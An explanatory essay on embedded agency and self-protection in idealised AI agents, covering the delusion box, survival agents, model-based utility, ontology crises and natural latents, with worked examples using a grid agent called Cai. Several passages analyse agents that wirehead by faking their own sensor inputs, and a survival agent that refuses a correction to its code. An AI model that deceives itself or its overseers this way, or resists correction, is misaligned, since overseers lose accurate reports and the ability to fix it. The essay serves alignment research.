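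Self-AIXI's prior makes this expectation harder to reach than it should be, because it treats the agent and the environment as independent. It weights each combination of a policy π and an environment ν by 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν)), where K is the length of the shortest description. The effect of an anvil on a circuit may therefore have to appear in the descriptions of both the environment and the policy. An effect that takes 20 bits to describe would then lower the combination's weight by a factor of 2^40 instead of 2^20.

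*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the separation between the agent and its surroundings. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both together, including how the agent learns. A fact that affects both needs to be stated only once, and the prior favours universes with a short joint description. The framework's predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and offers an alternative to reflective oracles.

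The paper's stated contributions concern other agents. Two copies of an embedded agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect) because each can recognise that the other will choose as it does. This kind of self-knowledge does not imply knowledge of damage, since an agent may predict every move its copy makes without knowing what heat does to the chips they both run on.

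The agent's hypotheses can nevertheless represent damage, because they include all computable universes, and in some of these a falling weight makes the agent's later actions random. The convergence theorem that the framework builds on guarantees that the agent's predictions approach the truth along the history it experiences, provided that the true universe is among its hypotheses. It does not guarantee accurate predictions about an anvil that the agent has never dropped. For these idealised agents, then, premise 1 holds in a weak form. The right hypothesis is available, but the problem is again probability, since nobody has shown that the agent will find that hypothesis likely enough in time.

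Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *space-time embedded intelligence* makes damage to the agent part of the model. In its most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, much as Cai is a block of tiles, and anything that overwrites those bits changes the agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. They also leave aside more radical departures from AIXI, such as Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism.

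## Preferences about sensor readings, about one's own body and about the world

An agent that can represent damage to its hardware still needs a reason to avoid it. Under Premise 2, the agent has a reason because it wants something to be true of the physical world, and broken hardware would make that harder to achieve. A designer could instead make the agent want certain sensor readings, as AIXI wants reward, or want its own body to stay intact. All three kinds of agent can have reasons to protect themselves, but they protect different parts and do different things once they are safe.

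### Painting the lens

Suppose Cai has a camera that shows ten tiles, all black at first, and has ten steps. In each step Cai can turn one tile grey, and its score for that step is the number of grey tiles in the picture. Turning one tile grey in every step earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If Cai instead spends the first step painting the lens grey, it scores nothing in that step, but the picture shows ten grey tiles in each of the remaining nine. This earns 9 × 10 = 90, so an agent that maximises this score paints the lens.

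Now let the score be the number of tiles that really are grey. Honest work still earns 55, while painting earns 0, assuming Cai cannot work blind.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave this kind of shortcut a general form, the delusion box. The agent's action has two parts. One part affects the surroundings in the usual way, and the other is a small program, d. When the surroundings send back an observation o_e, the box applies d to it, and the agent receives d(o_e). At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that it controls a box and has to discover this by exploring.

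Ring and Orseau compared four agents, all patterned on AIXI, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future. The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, and reward is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

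P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.5 on average without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. One that earns 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure, so higher earnings can delay use of the box but don't remove the incentive to use it.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It can program the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If real success takes 20 steps and the faked series takes 5, the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2^(5−20), or about 1 in 33,000.

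The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It learns that it has a box before it learns exactly how its surroundings behave, because it makes fewer mistakes in learning about the box. It then programs the box to send observations that are easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box. It prefers observations that rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible, and it can learn nothing from a box it has programmed itself except that the box exists, so it still has more to learn from its surroundings. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They argued for most of these results without fully proving them.

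The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is also a function of its inputs. It avoids the box because a program it wrote itself cannot surprise it, and it does not care how the world turns out. It would turn a tile grey only to see what happened next, so it is of little use to a designer who wants grey tiles. Sensory preferences do not always lead to self-deception, but this agent avoids it because of what its utility happens to measure.

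### When the world can overwrite the agent

The agents described so far lose nothing by using the box, because nothing can damage them. Ring and Orseau then moved each agent's code into the environment, which could read and rewrite it. A separate computer of unlimited speed ran whatever code it found there. They also introduced a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise.

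Under certain conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent. Suppose the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and sets the box to show zeros. The original agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Its reward is then 1 while its code is intact and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it, which is the survival agent's utility function. The agent needs to fake only the reward, so it can keep watching its real surroundings for threats.

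The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because their deceptions replace everything they see. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent needs information about its surroundings to live longer, but gathering it means making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it must stay intelligent to learn, but survival alone does not achieve its goal.

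These results complicate Bensinger's argument. An agent with purely sensory preferences can have a strong reason to protect its hardware, provided it knows that the world can rewrite its code, so self-protection alone does not require Premise 2. A Cai that scored itself by its camera picture would paint the lens grey, then guard the painted lens, the circuit that reads it and the code that counts the grey. It would have no reason to keep the lens clear or to keep turning tiles grey. World preferences matter because they make the agent maintain its hardware in the condition the outside task requires.

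### Utility defined on a model of the world

A natural first repair is to replace the reward with a utility function, written by the designer, that assigns a value to every possible future history. Anja, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed this in *universal agents and utility functions*, comparing AIXI to an agent that tries to raise the bars on a screen without connecting them to anything in its environment.

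Alex Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replied that this helps only a little. The history includes the agent's actions, so the designer can give low utility to any action that looks like tampering. But this again requires a hand-coded list of rules, now for the sensors, and the agent will exploit any flaw in it. For example, a ban on painting the lens would not stop the agent from holding a grey card in front of it.

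Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then compute utility from the states of that model. Hibbard introduces the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on a model of the dogs that he built from observations, rather than on what he currently sees. A film on television would give his senses false information, but it would not mislead him about the dogs, because he knows that films are make-believe.

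For the first step, Hibbard's agent selects the single most probable program given the history h:

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q), over all programs q.

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the history, and ρ(q) is the prior, which is higher for shorter programs. For example, a program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin program gives them 0.125. If the fair-coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high, so the agent chooses that program as its model.

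The chosen program q0 has internal states, which represent the parts of the world that the agent cannot see directly. Since q0 may involve chance, a history can be compatible with several sequences z of internal states. The utility of the history is the average over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q0) · u_q0(h, z), summed over z.

Suppose Cai's model describes the tiles, the camera and the effect of paint on a lens. Cai has painted the lens and sees grey. According to the model, the paint would produce this picture whether or not the tiles had changed, so the probability that any tile is grey is still 0, and u(h) is 0. If Cai had instead treated three tiles with a method that works nine times in ten, u(h) would be 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, even if Cai never looked at them again.

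Hibbard's u(h) is still a function of the history, which is all the information any agent has, but it is easier to specify. Anja's proposal requires the designer to decide how much a grey picture is worth after every possible sequence of actions. Under Hibbard's, the designer specifies how much grey tiles are worth, and the model determines which histories are evidence of grey tiles, so the designer doesn't have to list cases such as paint, grey cards and loose cables.

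The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned its model, so something still has to connect the two. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. When the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the utility function can refer to it directly. When the designer knows nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world is an intermediate case, in which the designer supplies specifications, such as descriptions, images or recordings, for the agent to match to structures in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard also gives the agent a training period, during which a separate utility function rewards it for learning a good model, before it switches to its mature utility function.

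Hibbard demonstrated model-based utility functions on two simple examples, but acknowledged that he had not proved the approach for a broad class of agents. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) still recommends them as the way to avoid self-delusion. For systems embedded in the real world he adds a self-modelling framework, partly so that they can evaluate increases in their computing resources. He thus seems to have thought that an agent with a utility function defined on the outside world would value better hardware only if it also modelled itself, as premise 1 requires.

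### Mennen's variant of AIXI

Mennen's own proposal keeps all of AIXI's hypotheses instead of selecting the most probable. Everything that happens depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so he defines utility on those two things. In the notation used earlier for AIXI, the agent chooses

a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ [ Σ U(q, a_1 … a_m) · 2^(−l(q)) ].

The inner sum covers every program q that prints the percepts e_1 … e_m when it reads the actions a_1 … a_m. U replaces the rewards r_t + … + r_m in AIXI's formula. For Cai, U would run the program with the given actions, look for tiles inside the computation and count the grey ones. Mennen claimed that with this formula "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward, and is named after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through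 a wire.

As written, the formula distorts Cai's reasons for protecting itself, because it counts only programs that keep printing percepts until step m. If Cai's percepts would stop earlier in some world, that world contributes 0 to the sum, however many grey tiles it contains. A Cai with positive utilities would therefore refuse to give up its body even to turn the whole grid grey, and one with negative utilities would favour death. Martin and colleagues found the same dependence on where zero is set in agents that maximise reward. The sum could instead include every program that matches the percepts so far, as it does in Mennen's formula for endless lives, but a designer would then have to specify the agent's actions after its percepts stop.

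An agent that lives forever may keep putting off the action it needs to take. Mennen illustrates this with two actions, a and b. The agent's utility is 1 − 1/n if it first chooses b at step n, and 0 if it never chooses b. At every step it can do better by waiting a little longer, so it chooses a forever and its utility is 0. If a is "upgrade the hardware once more" and b is "start turning tiles grey", an agent that values its hardware purely as a means might keep upgrading and never start on the tiles. Mennen rules out such cases by requiring that two plans have close utilities if they agree for long enough.

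### Mistaking the camera for the world

Bensinger expected the kind of preferences Mennen described to make wireheading more tractable, but he did not think they would solve the problem. A Cartesian agent that cares about the world may still mistake tampering with its camera for changing the world.

The painted lens shows how the mistake could arise. Suppose that two programs fit everything Cai has seen so far. In program A, the grid sends its picture straight to Cai, and the action "paint" turns ten tiles grey. In program B, a camera stands between Cai and the grid, and "paint" covers the lens. Both predict a grey picture. Honest work is worth 55 tile-steps under either program, while painting is worth 90 under A and 0 under B. An agent that weighs both programs will paint if

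P(A) × 90 > 55, which means P(A) > 61%.

Program A has no camera to describe, so it may well be shorter. Being 10 bits shorter would give it odds of about 1,000 to 1. The agent would then paint the lens because it aims to make the tiles grey and wrongly believes that painting the lens will do so.

Hibbard's agent is more prone to this mistake because it plans with its single most probable model. If these were the only two programs, it would paint as soon as A's probability passed 50%. At 55%, an agent that weighed both programs would value painting at 49.5 and keep working.

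Evidence can correct the error. If a smudge on the lens stays in the same corner of the picture as the camera turns, program A needs extra code to make a grey patch follow Cai's gaze around the grid, and that code will soon be longer than a description of a camera. Program B was already among the agent's hypotheses. Bensinger's objection, much like the dispute over the anvil, is therefore about what the agent considers probable before it has the relevant experience.

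Bridge hypotheses would help with this. Every hypothesis of an agent like Cai must specify which tiles make up its sensor, so Cai cannot adopt a shorter hypothesis that leaves the sensor out. Cai could still be wrong about what paint does to those tiles, but that would be an ordinary mistake about physics. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that agents with inaccurate models fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

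The Cartesian design has another limit, which more experience with cameras would not remove. Mennen's formula evaluates U outside every program it ranges over, so none of those programs can represent a change to that calculation. Representing such a change requires the calculation to be part of the world.

### An agent made of the world's own bits

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) places the agent inside its environment in two stages. A space-embedded agent's code and memory are stored in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its own next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run, which may be different. A machine outside the environment, with unlimited computing power, still runs the agent's code. A space-time-embedded agent has no outside machine. The environment computes the agent, so the agent can use only as much time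 and memory as the environment provides.

Once the environment can write anything it likes into the agent, separate channels for actions and observations become unnecessary. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of a history is then

V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) · [γ_t · u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)], summed over every possible π_t.

Here ρ is the probability that the world's laws turn the history so far into π_t, u is the utility of the history, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the initial program π_1 of at most l bits that has the highest value.

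Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maximum at later steps. After the first step, ρ determines everything, including what happens to the agent.

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a cellular automaton in which the agent starts as a square block of cells. The agent's goal depends entirely on u. In one of their examples, u is 1 as long as a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that avoids them longest. Alternatively, π_t can cover the whole environment from the second step on, and u can count the live cells anywhere in it. Cai's goal is the same as this second example, but with grey tiles in place of live cells.

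The formula can reproduce Bensinger's inference in a small case. Suppose the designer cares only about how many tiles are grey after ten steps and has two candidate programs. The worker turns one tile grey per step, but at the start of each step there is a 20% risk that a glider will permanently wreck the worker. The shielder spends its first step building a perfect shield and then turns nine tiles grey. The worker's expected total is 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰, or about 3.6 tiles, so the shielder does better. If the risk is only 1% per step, the worker's expected total rises to about 9.5 tiles, and the worker does better. A utility function defined only over grey tiles therefore determines how much protection the hardware deserves.

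However, the person who evaluates the formula makes that choice. Orseau and Ring themselves say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. The winning program might reason about its own hardware, or it might follow a fixed routine that happens to include building a shield. It need not represent u, in which case it has no goal unit to protect. The formula thus supports the claim that good designs for world goals include self-protection, but it does not show that an agent with such a goal would work this out for itself. Bensinger needs the agent to do so if programmers are to be spared the work.

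Evaluating the formula also requires knowing ρ, which amounts to knowing how the universe works, and Orseau and Ring admit that this knowledge is largely missing. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* criticizes AIXI for defining rationality only in terms of an agent much bigger than its environment, and mentions Orseau and Ring's framework as one way of thinking about the problem. The framework removes the oversized agent, but whoever selects π_1 still has to compare every program of up to l bits.

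This helps explain why Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. AIXI's assumptions are unrealistic, but they make it possible to prove that AIXI will learn certain things. Without them, very little holds for every environment. Orseau and Ring note that when the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any given agent, some environment detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. In a companion paper about agents whose memories the world can alter, Orseau and Ring found that it is hard to guarantee that memories are trustworthy, even with infinite computing power. That result also matters for Hibbard's construction, because a utility calculated from a stored history is only as reliable as the store. The framework is best taken as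 a precise statement of the problem, in which a designer chooses between the heart and the tiles by specifying u.

### Wanting to keep a body

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, introduced earlier for its definition of embodiment, proposes artificial agents with a homeostatic drive, a drive to keep themselves in working order. These agents can die, which means entering a terminal state in which their sensors, policy and actuators no longer work and from which they cannot recover. An agent keeps its integrity as long as such a state has not become inevitable. Its health is the probability that it will keep its integrity over some period, and its vulnerability is the extent to which changes in the world can reduce that probability.

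The paper argues that to stay healthy for long in an unpredictable world, an agent should seek empowerment, the capacity to bring about a wide variety of future states. In a world without chance, empowerment can be measured as the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. If Cai has four actions with four different results, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a broken motor makes two of the actions do the same thing, its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore avoids death and injuries that reduce its options, without a rule for each.

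This reduces hand-coding without requiring the designer to specify a goal in the outside world. According to the paper, the drive should also make agents learn causal models that remain useful in new situations, and give them a reason to keep other agents they depend on in good condition. The paper outlines a reinforcement-learning framework for examining these ideas.

Embodiment alone does not imply a drive to persist, though the paper calls that drive fundamental to an embodied agent. Cai is fully embodied, yet it will give up its body when doing so yields more grey tiles. Evolution gives organisms this drive because lineages without it die out. A designer who wants it in a machine has to add it, and it will then compete with the machine's other purposes. Burning fuel uses up an option, and so does turning a tile grey if the change is irreversible, so an agent that values its options for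 their own sake has some reason to do neither.

### Upgrades and copies

A preference about one's own body also needs a definition of the body. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has the strictest definition possible, which requires its code to be identical to the original. Suppose the agent expects to last 100 steps as it is, and a one-line correction would let it last 1,000. The corrected code would differ from the original at every later step, so the agent's utility would be 0 instead of 100, and it would refuse the correction.

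A less strict designer might accept any change that leaves 99% of the parts in place. If the agent compares each new version with the previous one, a long series of acceptable changes can replace almost everything. After 70 random replacements of 1% each, only about half of the original parts remain. If the agent compares each new version with the original, it can accept one such change and must then refuse nearly all further repairs. Defining the body by its behaviour doesn't help much either. A faster chip that gives the same answers would pass, but an upgrade that improves the agent's decisions would count as a loss because it changes the agent's behaviour.

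Copies raise similar questions. Suppose engineers copy the agent's code to a second machine and erase the first. The agent has died if its utility function refers to a place, but has survived if the function refers to a pattern wherever it occurs. In the second case, a backup in a vault would satisfy the function just as well, even if nobody ever ran it. If every copy adds to the total utility, the agent has a reason to fill the world with copies of itself. Orseau and Ring's heart pattern can drift away from the cells where it started, and they observe that the boundary between agent and environment may soon blur or disappear. They list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework allows people to discuss, but do not answer it.

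The embodiment paper offers a partial answer by drawing the boundary of the self around what the agent can reliably control, predict and coordinate with. This boundary will move, and it could come to include a prosthetic arm or a dependable partner. The definition doesn't require a list of parts, and the paper presents this flexibility as a benefit because it may lead agents to care for others. It seems less dependable as a way to protect hardware, because a sensor that has begun to fail is harder to predict and so might drop out of the self just when it needs repair.

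Cai can leave these questions open. It values its hardware only as a means, so it compares how many grey tiles it expects from each option. Suppose Cai expects to turn 100 tiles grey if it stays as it is. A copy on a faster machine would turn 200 tiles grey, but running the copy means erasing Cai, and there is a 40% chance that a copying error would make the copy useless. The expected total is 0.6 × 200 = 120 tiles, so Cai agrees to the copy. If the chance of an error were 60%, the expected total would be 80 and Cai would refuse. Whether the copy would *be* Cai does not affect the calculation. Having two copies does not in itself double the count either, because a tile that both have worked on is still one grey tile.

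Cai needs to know which machines its decisions control. If two copies run the same program on the same inputs, a plan that works for one may fail when both follow it, for example because they collide on the same tile. Which machines it controls is a question about cause and effect, or about how to reason when several machines compute the same decision. The answer doesn't depend on which copy is the "real" Cai.

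The advantage disappears if the goal mentions the agent. Suppose Cai wanted as many tiles as possible to be turned grey *by Cai*. It would then have to decide whether to count tiles that the copy turned grey, and the designer would again have to say which upgrades and copies were still Cai.

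## Stating a goal in physical terms when the physics may be revised

Cai's goal mentions grey tiles, and Cai's world really does consist of tiles. The designer of an agent in the physical world cannot be sure that the goal's terms match the world in this way. As the agent learns, it may replace its basic description of the world with one that lacks the terms in which the designer stated its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) notes that such an ontology change is not a problem for an agent that only wants reward, because its possible inputs stay the same whatever theory it uses to predict them. An agent with a world preference has to find its goal again in each new description. If it does not, premise 2 fails, however well the agent understands its own hardware.

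### The diamond maximiser

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because its amount seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. A companion article, *Ontology identification*, assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the world, and meets no other agents like itself. Under these assumptions, the designer still has to say what counts as diamond.

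Mennen's variant of AIXI needs a utility function that counts the things the designer cares about inside each program. No general rule exists for doing this, because a program that correctly predicts a webcam's pictures may represent atoms in any format, or not at all. *Ontology identification* gives an extreme example in which the program simulates a universe where an advanced civilisation evolves, and that civilisation predicts the webcam's next bits. To count real diamonds, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and work out what its members believe about diamonds in the world outside.

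A designer who knew only the atomic physics of 1900 might require every hypothesis to be a simulation of classical atoms, with carbon labeled type 6. To measure diamond, the utility function would count type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others. Suppose the agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It has no hypothesis in which the world consists of quantum fields, so its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer.

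Allowing quantum hypotheses would not help if the utility function stayed the same. Suppose the agent assigns 99.9% probability to worlds of quantum fields and 0.1% to the atomic world with the giant computer. Its utility function returns 0 for all the quantum worlds because those worlds contain no objects it counts as type 6. A factory would produce a million diamonds if the quantum theory is right and none in the atomic world. An odd pattern of radio signals would produce one diamond in the atomic world. The agent values the factory at 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0 and the signals at 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so it sends the signals.

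Common sense suggests that the agent should redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing its goal. *Ontology identification* calls this kind of redefinition the utility rebinding problem and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it. A formula would also have to settle cases that the old goal didn't distinguish, such as carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that didn't know about neutrons could have had no preference about them.

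The same thing could happen to Cai. Suppose Cai discovers that each tile is a block of nine smaller cells, and that its sensor reports a tile as grey when at least five of the nine are grey. Cai can turn 45 cells grey. If a grey tile is one with a grey majority, Cai should turn five cells grey in each of nine tiles. If all nine cells must be grey, that plan produces no grey tiles, and Cai should complete five tiles instead. While Cai believed that tiles had no parts, the two definitions agreed on every tile, so nothing in its original goal favours either, and whoever writes the rebinding rule is making a decision about values when they choose between them.

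Even an agent with perfectly correct physics could lose its goal when it changes how it represents the world. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would keep looking for more efficient ones. According to *Ontology identification*, a discovery about how best to *represent* diamonds would probably come long before a discovery about what diamonds are made of.

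The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but "programmer" must also have a meaning in the new description. If the agent's goals define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may find only fields in that description and no programmers. Another approach is to restrict hypotheses to a language that represents causes and categories explicitly. The utility function could then search each new model for the causes of pictures of diamonds, or for things with the right structure, such as units made of six similar parts and bonded to four units of the same kind. Hibbard's plan to match a designer's specifications to a learned model took this approach, which reduces the problem to finding a description of diamond that still applies when the model changes.

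### Translating the goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposed a procedure for such translations. Both the old and the new model have a finite number of hidden states. In each step, the agent performs an action x, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. The matrix T^x gives the probability of each new state given the current state, and the matrix A gives the probability of each reading given the new state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

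The procedure looks for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. It also looks for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. If the maps are good and we translate a state of the new model into the old one with φ, use the old model to predict the effect of action x, and translate the answer back with φ⁻¹, the result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

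De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · log₂(p(i)/q(i)). It is zero when the approximation q equals p and grows when q gives a low probability to something that p expects. The procedure chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where each Σ runs over the actions and D adds up the divergences for all starting states. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.) The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it:

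U₁(s) = Σ φ(z | s) · U₀(z), summed over the old states z.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values and found several local optima. In the best one, φ matched the two ends with the old ends, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the middle square between the old second and third squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

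The procedure does less well with a different goal. Suppose that the agent assigns a utility of 1 to the old second square, −1 to the old third square and 0 to the ends. The middle square of the new corridor then has a utility of 0.503 − 0.496 = 0.007, slightly better than an end. Because the corridor is symmetrical, reflecting both maps from left to right gives another solution with exactly the same total divergence, but in that solution the middle square has a utility of −0.007. If the agent must choose between the middle and an end, its choice depends on which solution the search happened to find.

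The arbitrariness can also reverse a goal. Suppose Cai cares about a single tile under a lid. In the old model the tile is grey or black, Cai's only action flips its colour, and the sensor always shows the lid. The new model has two states, P and Q, and the action swaps them. Matching P with grey and Q with black gives a total divergence of 0, and so does matching P with black and Q with grey. Cai tries to keep the tile in state P under one translation and in state Q under the other. A cautious translation that divided each state equally would have a divergence of 4 bits, one for each of the two states in each direction, so the procedure chooses one of the two extremes instead.

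De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, never on the names of the states, so the two translations are equally good. Letting Cai look under the lid would break the tie. The procedure is therefore least reliable for facts that leave no trace in the agent's readings, and a designer uses a world preference partly to cover such facts.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was not practical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he left open what to do when they are replaced. An agent could need a new translation because it upgraded its own camera.

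### Variables that two models must share

John Wentworth, who researches how agents form abstractions, described a similar difficulty with human values, which he called the pointers problem. People care about things like whether a friend is happy or a forest is healthy. These are variables in a person's model of the world. The person does not observe them directly, and they do not appear in fundamental physics. A designer who wants a machine to serve such values needs a pointer from the variable in the person's model to whatever corresponds to it in the machine's model. Sometimes nothing in the machine's model corresponds to it, for example when a person wants a ghost to be at peace.

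Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a pointer is certain to exist. Suppose that a person and a machine make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, which are variables that neither observes directly. The person's variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), so that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂;
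- redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so that either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions. Any moderately large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in two well-separated portions are nearly independent.

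Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of *any* latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ in the machine's model. This is because the machine's variable must contain everything the two parts have in common, including Λ. They also proved the converse. X₁ and X₂ each count as mediators, so the machine might use either one as its latent variable. The person can be sure of recovering Λ either way only if each part determines Λ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

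The results still hold approximately when their conditions are slightly violated. If the mediation condition for the machine's variable fails by at most ε bits, and each part leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then the machine's variable leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Suppose that two cameras watch a tile that is equally likely to be grey or black, and that each independently misreports the colour 1% of the time. One camera's report leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the colour. Any variable in Cai's new model that fully explains why the cameras agree therefore leaves at most about 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit if Cai had no information. The new theory may describe the tile in entirely different terms, but that variable must still contain most of the information about its colour.

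This result is stronger than what de Blanc's procedure offers, and it does not require a search for a best match. Its conditions also show which goals are at risk. The tile under the lid leaves no readable trace anywhere, so the redundancy condition fails and the theorem does not apply. The old and new models must agree about X₁ and X₂, so the old theory must have been right about at least those parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell also require both agents to agree on how to divide the observations into parts, and they leave the agents to work out which word refers to which latent, which is hard.

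Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds often converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks contain structures that people can interpret, which suggests that many ordinary goals can refer to natural concepts. But an agent that maximises the amount of diamond would produce materials unlike any it has observed. Two tests for diamond that always gave the same result in nature might give different results for those materials, and a variable that was a natural latent for the old observations might not be a natural latent for the new ones.

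### Preferences about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) state every goal of the agent as a preference about which computations the universe runs, so no discovery in physics can remove the terms a goal uses. For example, 7 × 9 is still a computation with a definite result even if a new theory replaces atoms with fields.

Kosoy and Appel considered preferences about physical states and rejected them. Each hypothesis in their framework can have its own set of physical states, so a goal about diamonds would need a separate map from each set to the designer's concept of diamond. They regard such a map as another bridge, with the same disadvantages as the bridge in a Cartesian agent. For example, once a hypothesis contains a map that picks out paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of nature doubles whenever all paperclips are red. No physicist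 would take the resulting hypothesis seriously, because paperclips have no special place in physics, but it would be fairly simple for the agent.

A hypothesis in the framework is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. For example, if a computer is about to print the result of a long calculation, an agent that is unsure of the result is also unsure what will appear on the screen, but it knows that the two will match. The agent is "infra-Bayesian" because it may hold a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian agent holds one, and it chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. Before running a program, it can allow every probability from 0 to 1 that the program will output a 1.

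The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out which programs the physical world runs. In an interview with Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained the idea without the mathematics: the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different under the program's different outputs. For a single program that outputs 0 or 1, let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions over physical states that go with each output. Then

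probability that the world runs the program ≥ ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|, summed over the physical states x.

Suppose a lamp is on with probability 90% if the program outputs 1, and 20% if it outputs 0. The sum is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4, so the world runs the program with probability at least 70%. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, the bound would be 0. The agent must be uncertain about the output for the comparison to make sense. An agent that already knows that 2 + 2 = 4 has no second case to compare, and the transform's result is always that the universe runs "2 + 2".

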